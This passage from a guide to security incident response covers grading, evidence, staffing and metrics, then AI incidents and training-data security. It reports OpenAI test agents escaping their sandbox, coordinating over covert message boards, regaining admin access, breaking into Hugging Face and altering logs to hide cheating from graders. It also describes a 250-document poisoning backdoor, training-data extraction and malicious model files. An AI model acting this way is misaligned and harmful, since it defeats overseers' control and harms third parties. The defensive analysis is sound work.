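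At 2 p.m. on Wednesday another alert shows that the project manager's account has downloaded 900 documents. A different analyst phones her, learns that she has been in the office all week, and declares an incident. The team has to choose between cutting the thief off and watching for a while to learn what he wants. Nelson and colleagues warn that watching gives an attacker time to break into other systems, and that the team should consult its lawyers first. Documents are still leaving the company, so the team suspends the account at 3 p.m. It also ends every open session, because changing the password alone might leave the thief logged in.

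Once the team has contained what it can see, it searches for other users who entered their details on the same fake page and for anything the thief left behind. At 11 a.m. on Thursday it finds an access key that the thief created on Tuesday for an automated program. The key still opens the document store although the account is suspended, so an analyst cancels the key. Nelson and colleagues stress this search because a superficial one can leave an intruder active on other systems indefinitely.

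To begin recovery, staff check that the backups are clean, then compare them with the live documents in case the thief altered anything. The project manager gets a new login and a physical security key, which will not work on a fake login page. The owner of the document store confirms that it is running normally, and the team watches it closely for a few more weeks.

The after-action report sets out what happened, what the team did and what should change. In this case the most useful finding is probably that the first analyst closed the alert on Monday. The company could require a phone call whenever someone logs in from an unfamiliar place, or buy security keys for all staff. If the company decides the keys cost too much this year, the security committee has to accept the remaining risk.

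### Severity, command and the call to an executive

Response teams cannot work through incidents in order of arrival, so they grade them. NIST suggests weighing how important the affected system is, how badly the incident disrupts work, what data it exposes, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker seems to be and whether the company can recover. Each organisation sets its own grades. A simple scale might look like this:

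| Grade | Example | Response | Who must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, low | Antivirus software blocks a malicious file on one laptop | Next working day | Duty analyst |
| 3, moderate | A stolen login, with no sign that the thief opened anything sensitive | Within an hour | Response manager and system owner |
| 2, high | A stolen login that the thief used to copy confidential documents | Immediate, until contained | CISO and lawyers |
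| 1, critical | An intruder controls a system that holds the company's most valuable data | Immediate, with staff from other teams | Chief executive and board |

The first grade is a guess that the team has to revise as evidence arrives. The stolen login looks like a 3 when the analyst picks up the phone, and becomes a 2 when she sees which documents were taken.

From grade 2 upwards, most companies appoint an incident commander, a role borrowed from firefighting. NIST calls this person the "incident lead" and recommends considering one for every incident. The commander assigns tasks, keeps a record of decisions and makes sure two people don't change the same system at once. She usually leaves the technical work to others, since an engineer absorbed in a log file loses track of the rest of the response. During the incident she may direct people senior to her. In a long incident, she hands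 over to a named successor at a set time.

The commander also decides when to bring in management. NIST distinguishes escalation, putting more people or time into the response, from elevation, involving a higher level of management. An incident can need one without the other. A large but routine virus outbreak might require ten more analysts, while a single stolen file could need a decision from the chief executive.

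The team has good reason to wake an executive when the company needs a decision before morning that the team has no authority to make, such as shutting down a service that customers rely on. It also has good reason when the damage may be permanent, a legal reporting deadline may have started, or a journalist already knows about the incident. The plan should name a deputy for each executive and state what the commander may do if neither answers within, say, 15 minutes, because waiting longer for a reply could leave the attacker several more hours to act.

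### Evidence and legal privilege

Investigators need evidence to establish what happened, and the company may later need it in court. Much of it does not last. A mail system might delete its login records after 30 days, and the contents of a computer's memory disappear when somebody switches the machine off. AI systems produce other kinds of evidence, such as records of what users asked a model to do.

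So on Wednesday afternoon an analyst copies the login records and calculates a digital fingerprint of the copy, which would no longer match if anyone changed the file. She also records who handles the copy and when, which lawyers call the chain of custody. Nelson and colleagues do not expect formal custody procedures for every incident, since most malware cases never reach a prosecutor. They advise weighing the chance of prosecution against the cost of storing the data and keeping the equipment needed to read it. The team should keep its own notes off any system the thief can read, which in this case includes email.

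Legal privilege lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers from opponents in court. Many companies therefore have outside lawyers hire the investigators after a serious breach, but this does not always keep the investigators' report privileged. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers suing over a 2019 breach the report that the security company Mandiant had written about it. Lawyers had commissioned the report, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had shared the findings with about 50 employees, an accountant and several regulators.

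Five years earlier, the retailer Target had kept most of the investigation by its lawyers private by running a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes. Legal privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot use it to hide when an attacker got in.

However, secrecy makes it harder to learn from an incident. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit may ask investigators for a spoken briefing instead of a written report, and the engineers who need to fix the problem may never hear the details. Running two investigations avoids some of this, but it costs more and the same busy witnesses have to give their accounts twice.

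### Staffing around the clock

Staffing one seat day and night means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each if nobody is ever absent. Allowing ten weeks a year for leave, public holidays, sickness and training leaves each person 42 working weeks, or 1,680 hours. Covering the seat for all 8,736 hours of a 52-week year therefore takes 5.2 people. If each of the three daily shifts overlaps the next by half an hour for handover, the figure rises to about 5.5. A company that wants two analysts on duty, so that one can phone people while the other keeps watching, needs 11.

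A small company can't justify staffing a response team around the clock for a few serious incidents a year. It can hire a contractor to watch the alerts and keep its own staff on call, or divide the day between offices in different time zones. A contractor sees attacks on many customers, so it may recognise one sooner than a single customer would. But NIST points out that contractors often have privileged access to their customers' systems, so a break-in or a dishonest employee at the contractor threatens all of its customers. The contract should specify whether the contractor may disconnect a machine or only report it.

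To keep analysts alert, Dartmouth College's *Improving Cybersecurity Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Skills, Dynamics and Effectiveness* (2017), the final report of a study with George Mason University and Hewlett-Packard, recommends eight-hour shifts where possible and a 15-minute break about every two hours. It advises managers to let analysts choose when to take breaks, because a fixed timetable can interrupt a difficult task.

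### Time to detect and time to contain

Managers often judge response teams by their average time to detect an intrusion and their average time to contain it. Time to detect runs from the start of the intrusion to its discovery, and time to contain runs from discovery to the point where the attacker can do no more harm. Both matter because an attacker can copy much more in three days than in one hour, but both averages depend on how the company defines the start and end of each period.

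In the stolen login case, the thief got in at 9 a.m. on Monday and the company recognised the incident 53 hours later, at 2 p.m. on Wednesday. A manager who wanted a better figure could count Monday evening's alert as the detection and report about half a day. Containment took another 21 hours, because the thief's key worked until Thursday morning. The team could claim it took one hour, because it suspended the account an hour after Wednesday's alert. The thief had access for 74 hours in all.

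Average detection times can mislead even when they are recorded honestly. If a company discovers nine intrusions after one hour each and a tenth after 200 days, its average time to detect is about 20 days, although the median is one hour. If it had never found the tenth, the average would have been one hour. Better monitoring can therefore make a team look worse by uncovering old intrusions that a weaker team would have missed. It makes sense to report the median and the longest case together, and to record who discovered each intrusion, because a team that learns of most intrusions from outsiders has a monitoring problem even if its average is low.

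Pressure to shorten containment time can lead an analyst to wipe a machine, which contains the incident quickly but destroys the evidence of how the attacker got in.

### What makes a team effective

Researchers know less about how incident response teams are organised than the number of handbooks suggests. Steinke, Bolunmez and colleagues (2015) note in *Improving Cybersecurity Incident Response Team Effectiveness Using Teams-Based Research* that these teams are a relatively new type and have been studied less than other types of team.

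Many teams cannot judge their own performance. For *Computer Security Incident Response Team Effectiveness*, Van der Kleij, Kleinhuis and Young (2017) reviewed 31 publications and then interviewed senior staff at five Dutch teams for about two hours each. One interviewee told them, "We do not know how effective our services are." The interviews show how problems arise, but five are too few to show how common a problem is.

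A fire crew usually begins work as a team, whereas an incident often starts with one junior person on a helpdesk who has to decide whether to ask for help. Under time pressure, that person may mistake the problem for a familiar one, as the analyst did on Monday evening. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest written criteria for when to call others in, so that individuals don't have to make the judgement alone.

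Mistakes also cluster at handovers between shifts and between teams. Some analysts don't record the alerts they dismiss, so colleagues may investigate them again. Client companies also strain response teams by trying to fix a problem themselves all day and then calling in the evening or just before the weekend. When teams review incidents at all, they tend to choose the most damaging ones, although they may learn more from a near miss.

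The broader study by Dartmouth, George Mason and Hewlett-Packard included 52 focus groups with about 150 people from 17 organisations in five countries, and a survey of 88 professionals. In 80% of the focus groups, participants counted knowing who has which expertise among the most important qualities of a team. For example, an analyst who already knows which engineer understands the document store does not have to spend half an hour finding out.

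A serious incident also involves several teams at once, and strong teams do not necessarily work well together. A Dartmouth College report found that analysts who think highly of their own team sometimes trust other teams less. In other cases, an organisation's overall strength hid a weak team, and managers saw little urgency in improving it. The report recommends regular contact between teams, a named person in each to communicate with the others, and structured debriefs after both incidents and exercises. These measures cost little, but most of the evidence is what practitioners believe helps, which is weaker than a comparison of teams that did and did not adopt them.

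Exercises offer a more direct test. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary attack. In a simulation, they respond to a staged one on real or copied systems. A tabletop can reveal that two executives each think the other has the authority to shut down a service, or that the emergency phone list is stored on the server that fails in the scenario. Only a practical test will show whether the backups can be restored. Nelson and colleagues recommend including important suppliers in exercises, because their staff may be the only people able to cut off a rented system.

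Dartmouth's researchers treat the result of a scheduled exercise as a team's maximum performance, because everyone is rested and has the plan open, and they advise measuring ordinary work separately. A company could run a small unannounced test to see how it would handle an unusual login on a Monday evening, as long as the commander knows how to call it off if a real attack begins.

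## Responding to incidents that involve AI systems

The best-documented incident of this kind is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models. The models worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents were looking for the answers to the test when they escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company kept for internal use and was running with reduced safeguards.

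Hugging Face had to respond as the victim, and OpenAI as the owner of the agents. Most dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff let it continue |
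| 5 July | After a software server fails, responders find that someone has taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
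| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish reports |

### Attack or malfunction

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of signals, using a language model that sorts its security alerts. By then the agents had spent a weekend moving through several internal systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not always do so before.

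The company could tell that an AI system was attacking it, but not whose system it was. It thought someone had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or was using an open-weight one. Nobody there seems to have considered that an AI developer might have lost control of a test.

Suppose a company finds that its AI support assistant's account has emailed a customer list to an address nobody recognises. An outsider may have hidden an instruction in a message that the assistant read, an attack known as prompt injection. Someone may have stolen the assistant's login and sent the list without involving the model. Or the assistant may have misread an employee's request. The mail log would look much the same in all three cases.

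The response team should stop the emails before it investigates their cause, because customers' data is leaking whatever the cause is. It should identify the cause soon afterwards, since a new password would keep out a thief but wouldn't correct an assistant that misreads requests. An analyst can start by comparing the mail log with the assistant's sessions. If no session matches the email, somebody else was probably using the login. If one does, she can check the assistant's input from that session for an instruction that no authorised person wrote. The model's own error becomes the most likely explanation only if she finds no such instruction.

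This problem was harder for OpenAI's responders because the agents were supposed to be hacking. The alert on 27 June showed something scanning machines inside the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using a shared software server to pass messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. They may have thought that strange behaviour was normal in a hacking test, but knowing where the activity came from did not show whether the agents had exceeded their limits.

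METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did not notice that a thief was running up heavy model usage on one of its access keys. METR (2026) explained that its staff often run tests that consume huge amounts of model output and had grown used to odd error messages. METR was not paying for the usage, so it received no bill that might have alerted staff, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

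One remedy is to list, before a hacking test starts, the machines, accounts and outside addresses it may use. Any activity outside the list then stops the test automatically, and responders can work out the cause afterwards. Errors in the list will sometimes halt a harmless experiment, which is annoying when a run takes days, but the on-call analyst doesn't have to judge at night whether the activity is normal for a hacking test.

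Delay also does more damage when the intruder is software. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour, day and night. At OpenAI on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security monitoring tool.

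### Evidence that an AI system leaves

Login records and memory copies are still useful in an AI incident, but they do not explain why a model acted as it did. Investigators also need records of what the model read, what it did and which version was running. Running the model again is a poor substitute for these records, because it can respond differently to the same prompt.

| Record | What it helps establish | Common difficulty |
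|---|---|---|
| Prompts, documents read and outputs | What instructions the model received, and from whom | They may contain customers' private messages |
| Tool-call logs | Which files the system opened, and what it sent or changed | Several agents may share one login |
| Checkpoint hash, a digital fingerprint of the weights | Whether the approved model was the one running | It cannot show that the approved model was sound |
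| Data versions | What was in the training set or search index that day | A search index may change every hour |
| Settings and permissions | Which safeguards were on, and which tools the model could use | Engineers often change them without keeping the old ones |

A shared login caused difficulty at OpenAI, where many research tasks used it to reach the software server. An investigator can tell from such a login that some agent acted, but not which one.

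A model may also tamper with its own records. OpenAI found that the models in the incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide their cheating from the automated grader. The attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. A company could not be as confident that its logs were intact if it kept the only copy on a machine the agent controls. Still, Hugging Face was able to reconstruct the agents' actions from logs they had left on an outside machine.

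Many models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI searched this reasoning across millions of past runs and found quite explicit plans to deceive the grader. Investigators should treat written reasoning as a lead and check it against the tool-call logs, because it may be incomplete or may not match what the model then does.

Keeping all logs indefinitely would help investigators, but the logs of a popular assistant contain many medical questions, family disputes and other people's business secrets. Privacy law often limits how long a company may keep them and for what purpose. A workable compromise is to delete full conversations after a short period and keep hashes, tool names and times for longer. When the team declares an incident, it pauses deletion for the affected sessions only, restricts who can read them, and records when the pause ends. A slow intrusion may last longer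 than the retention period for full conversations, in which case the conversations that would have explained it will already have been deleted.

### When defensive tools refuse

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, so it used language models to rebuild the timeline and list the stolen credentials. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified these commercial models as Anthropic's.

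These safeguards respond mainly to what a user sends. A log of an intruder's activity is full of working attack commands and malicious code, so a request to explain it closely resembles a request for help with an attack. Adding "I am a defender" does not help much, because an attacker can say the same.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face estimated that the AI analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the evidence inside the company, which mattered because the logs referred to credentials that might still have worked. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models, it would have sent that evidence to the company whose agents had broken in, although neither company knew yet that the agents were OpenAI's.

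OpenCode, which makes an AI programming tool, had the same problem three months later. Overnight on 16–17 October, an intruder got into a system the company was retiring. The system held the keys that some customers of OpenCode's Console service used to access models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*.

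While OpenCode's engineers were trying to analyse the malicious code, the models they were using refused to process it. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that the problem ended when OpenCode gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified users less restricted models for defensive work. The attackers kept trying to break in for 48 hours, so a long wait for approval would have been a serious problem.

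Refusals also affect routine work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker.

Vetted access is a better answer than loosening the safeguards for everybody, which would also help attackers. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against having safeguards. With vetted access, the provider considers who is asking as well as what they send. However, a small company may not have applied before its first incident, and attackers gain a reason to steal verified accounts.

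SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises teams to test their chosen model on real malicious files before they need it, and to keep one they can run themselves. That requires suitable hardware and someone who knows what mistakes the model tends to make. Teams also need to check any timeline a language model produces against the raw logs, especially if it will go to a regulator or a court.

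### Containment

A team can often contain an AI system in stages. It can remove one tool, so that a customer support assistant, for example, can still answer questions but can't send email. It can revoke the assistant's credentials, which also locks out anyone who stole them. If the trouble began with a recent update, the team can restore an earlier checkpoint. It can also suspend the model altogether, which is usually the safest choice but the most disruptive if customers depend on it.

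Stopping one agent may not be enough, because the next can use whatever it left behind. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. The rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again. They later got round the network controls through a previously unknown flaw and replaced the old message board with a new one. Another group of agents regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the server's shared storage.

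OpenAI went much further after the alert of 19 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and at first blocked outgoing connections from every task in that research environment. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, which was rarely used. A company can suspend only the copies it knows about, so an up-to-date list of checkpoints saves time in an emergency.

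Locking down model weights has no effect on a copy that has already been stolen, but the incident response team can still close the route the thief used and revoke the thief's access. The team then has to establish which checkpoint was copied, whether it had undergone safety training, and what else was stored with it. A thief who has the weights but not the code needed to run them may return for the code.

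Stolen keys are easier to deal with, because the provider can revoke them. After the OpenCode breach, Anthropic revoked the keys it thought the intruder had reached, and Google suspended projects that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI helped restore customers' access and refunded the stolen credits. One customer put his losses at $1,700.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Safeguard advised OpenCode's customers to create new keys before revoking the old ones. This order keeps their products running. But a customer who sees the bill climbing should probably revoke the old key at once and accept an outage, because the thief can keep using it while the customer updates other systems.

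### Disclosure

Hugging Face published its account three days after the intruder's last known action. It said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but did not name them. It said it was still checking whether customers and partners were affected, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

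OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them during its own response, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation, so either company might have made the connection sooner if they had compared technical evidence on 17 July.

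OpenAI (2026) announced the link on 21 July and later said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its findings. It also asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Their report of 26 August is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, which are the most interesting for anyone who runs a response team.

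In covering OpenAI's own report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrated on the alerts that the company missed or did not act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treated the breach as a failure of incident response. OpenAI blamed the training of its models as much as its security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. Both explanations seem right, because better-behaved models would not have broken out, and a response team with clearer instructions could have stopped these models two weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

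OpenCode emailed its affected customers on the morning of 17 October, within hours of the breach, but according to Infobae some had already learned of it from unexpected charges. The company linked the theft to a "large-scale distillation attack", an attempt to train a cheaper model on the outputs of expensive ones. Some security specialists doubted this because nobody had shown what the thieves did with the outputs. Early notices should probably cover only what victims need to do, and discuss the motive once there is evidence for it.

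Notice can also come too late to be of much use. A portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June, but the notification came on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. By then, an organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left from the time of the access.

### Recovery and retraining

Hugging Face's own models had not misbehaved, so it could recover in the ordinary way. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and confirmed that nobody had altered the software it distributes.

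Recovery is harder when the fault may be in a model, because the team has to find out what caused it. If the support assistant followed an instruction in a customer's email, the company can limit what the assistant may do with outside messages instead of changing the model's weights. If the fault came from a bad document in the search index, removing the document may be enough. Retraining becomes necessary when the model learned the behaviour and controls outside the model cannot contain it well enough.

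A company that retrains a model also has to choose which checkpoint to start from. The agents that set up the second message board at OpenAI had been in training while the first was in use, so they may have learned to look for one, and rebuilding the server could not remove any such habit from the weights. The first known message dates from 12 May, and an agent wrote a file to the server as early as 20 April, so a checkpoint from June would have been a questionable starting point. OpenAI also found that the models had been cheating increasingly on unrelated training tasks, which makes it hard to identify a date before which checkpoints were unaffected. Because the model was an internal prototype, OpenAI could lock it away. If the model had been a company's one successful product, the company might have had to keep running it while training a replacement.

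Showing that a rare fault is gone takes a lot of testing. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) of seeing no failures. After *n* independent tasks with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with that confidence therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Even at a lower rate, a model that handles a million tasks a month could fail hundreds of times.

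Tests of the new model are reliable only if they resemble real use. OpenAI's agents misbehaved when they were given impossible tasks, when they could work for a long time, and when they read messages from other agents, so tests without those conditions might have missed the problem. The incident response team should recreate the circumstances of the incident, vary them, and run the same tests on the old and new models. If the old model also passes a test, that test is not detecting the fault.

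After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models attack the systems around ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use. This is encouraging for customers, but it is evidence about those protections, and the same weights could still behave badly in a research environment without them. OpenAI now approves a return to service one task at a time, with extra monitoring and limits on network access.

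### Published guidance

Response teams can get guidance from several bodies with different jobs. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the first CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. The team takes reports of flaws in AI systems and coordinates repairs with the companies that make them but, like most coordinating teams, cannot order them to act.

In January 2025 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. It explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about an AI incident or flaw, and how the agency may share that information. A company in Hugging Face's position could use the playbook to warn others about the intruder, but not to work out which machine to disconnect.

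OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, deal more directly with the response. OWASP's 2025 guide is for security staff who can handle an ordinary breach but are new to generative AI. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts NIST's response cycle to AI systems. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* argues that older playbooks do not suit agents, which range from assistants that people direct to systems that nobody supervises.

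CoSAI released its framework together with a paper on signing model files (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks*, 2025). Signing is useful in incident response because a responder restoring a clean model needs to check that the file is the one the developer approved.

A small company would probably do best to start with OWASP or CoSAI and to keep contact details for CISA and Carnegie Mellon in its plan. Most of this guidance covers attackers and software flaws, so a developer whose own model has misbehaved has less guidance to follow. In a set of slides, NIST listed reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, among the malfunctions that could count as AI incidents. It also asked whether such incidents are different and whether existing guidance is enough. One of its first two planned projects is an update of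 cybersecurity response practices for attacks on AI.

### Who joins the team and who commands

To handle an AI incident, an ordinary response team needs help from people it may never have met. Model researchers can say whether a behaviour is new and which training runs might have produced it. Safety staff can judge how dangerous it is and design the tests for recovery. Data owners know what changed in a training set or search index, and whether the team may keep a copy. Cluster engineers know how to stop a job without destroying evidence.

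The incident commander should normally come from the security response team, whatever the suspected cause. If the security team leads the response to attacks and the safety team leads the response to malfunctions, they first have to agree on which has occurred, and the evidence for that may take days to arrive. Researchers should advise the commander but not have a veto, since the commander may want to stop one of their own tests. When the danger comes mainly from the model's behaviour, the commander can hand over to someone from the safety team.

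OpenAI had much of the information it needed by late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify which teams take part and who can pause a model, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a return to service. The published plan does not name the people who will hold those powers.

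## Protecting training data and the model supply chain

A response team that has to retrain a faulty model needs records, kept at the time, of what data went into it. Developers copy web pages, buy datasets, pay contractors to write and label examples, and run software that strangers maintain. Their customers download the model or use it through other companies' software. An attacker can tamper at any of these points and will often pick a supplier, because suppliers tend to have weaker security than the developer.

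| Step | Threat | Main control | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Someone plants text where a crawler will copy it | Record each page's address, date and hash; filter the text | Harmful text that looks ordinary |
| Labelling | A contractor slips in bad examples | Log who wrote what; have a second person check a sample | A few bad examples outside the sample |
| Storage | An intruder alters or copies the dataset | Signatures; access by purpose | An employee who misuses legitimate access |
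| Training | A compromised software library runs inside the cluster | Approved versions only; no outside connections | A flaw in the approved version |
| Release | Someone publishes a malicious file under the developer's name | Signing; approval by two people | An attacker who controls the release system |
| Download | The file runs hidden code, or somebody has altered the model | Safer file formats; checking the signature | Bad behaviour that the model learned in training |

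### Keeping track of the data

A provenance record states where a piece of data came from, when the developer obtained it, on what terms, and what anyone has done to it since. It usually includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the data.

Large web datasets show why the date and hash matter. Publishers often distribute these datasets as lists of web addresses, so each developer downloads a new copy of the pages. If a site has closed, an attacker can buy its domain and post different content there. In May 2025 CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. It advises dataset publishers to attach a hash to each item so that developers can tell when a page has changed. The hash does not help if the page already contained malicious content when the publisher first copied it.

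An intruder inside the company who can edit a dataset can often edit the list of hashes stored beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake, because making a valid one requires a secret key that the company can keep on a separate system. An employee with permission to change and sign the data can still corrupt it, so the log should record who approved each change.

Access to data should depend on purpose as well as seniority. Suppose a support team keeps customers' conversations to investigate complaints, and a researcher asks to train a model on them. She may be senior enough to read any of the conversations, but the customers agreed only to their use in handling complaints. The data owner should refuse, or ask the customers for permission first.

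Companies can also store each customer's data separately, under its own encryption key. A stolen login then exposes less data, and deletion is simpler because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. However, destroying the key has no effect on unencrypted copies in training sets or on models trained on them.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

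Researchers used to measure data poisoning as a percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need to supply roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each, which sounds like a lot of work.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, because larger models need more text.

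The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the trigger activates. The model was supposed to write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense.

They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

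The researchers also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. They then used fine-tuning, a shorter, later round of training on chosen examples, to make Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the attack. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could bribe or join, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route less.

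Planting 250 web pages is not hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in the copies developers use. Wikipedia publishes those copies on a schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the copy will keep the edit even after a volunteer removes it from the site. Leaving very recent edits out of the copies would prevent much of this tampering.

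The paper concludes that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger training set offers more places to plant a document while the number needed stays about the same. That may be right, but the largest model tested is far smaller than a frontier model, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. A backdoor that made a coding assistant leak passwords might need many more examples. The paper also does not test whether a backdoor survives the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German test, more training on clean data slowly wore the backdoor away.

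Defenders will find it hard to spot 250 poisoned documents. If the average clean document has 1,000 tokens, the largest training set holds about 260 million documents, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. An automatic filter is more effective. If it catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000 to get 250 through, and 25,000 similar documents are easier to notice. If a backdoor is found later, the response team can use the provenance records to identify which checkpoints predate the bad data.

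### What a trained model gives away

Models also memorise some of their training data, and users can sometimes extract it. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, some of which contained people's contact details.

More recently, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without a bypass. From GPT-4.1, they recovered only 4%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and a famous novel is close to the worst case because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. A customer's email that appears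 once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted in full.

Because of that difference, removing duplicates before training is an inexpensive control. Developers can also strip out names and account numbers, or plant unique made-up sentences in the data and check later whether the model can complete them. Differential privacy goes further by adding noise during training so that no single record can change the model by more than a set amount. The noise also makes the model somewhat worse, and the guarantee is weaker for a fact that appears in many records. A recitation test covers only the prompts that testers thought to try.

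Often the best protection is not to train on the data. A company that wants its assistant to know about a customer's contracts can let the assistant look them up when that customer asks. The usual permission checks then apply, and deleting a contract removes it, except for any copies in the logs.

### Model files that run code

For years, developers shared many models in Pickle, a general-purpose Python file format. A model file needs to hold only numbers and a description of how they fit together, but a Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can include running a program. Anyone who loads an untrusted file may therefore run an attacker's code with access to everything their account can reach. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports a warning from security researchers at F5 Labs that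 attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files this way, and that a sharing site's scans do not guarantee a file is safe.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, holds only numbers and a short text header, so loading the file doesn't run any code. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most common software for training models, also block most Pickle instructions unless the user overrides the setting. Some models still need extra Python code from a separate file, and a user who agrees to run it again risks running malicious code, whatever format the weights are in.

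### What a signature proves

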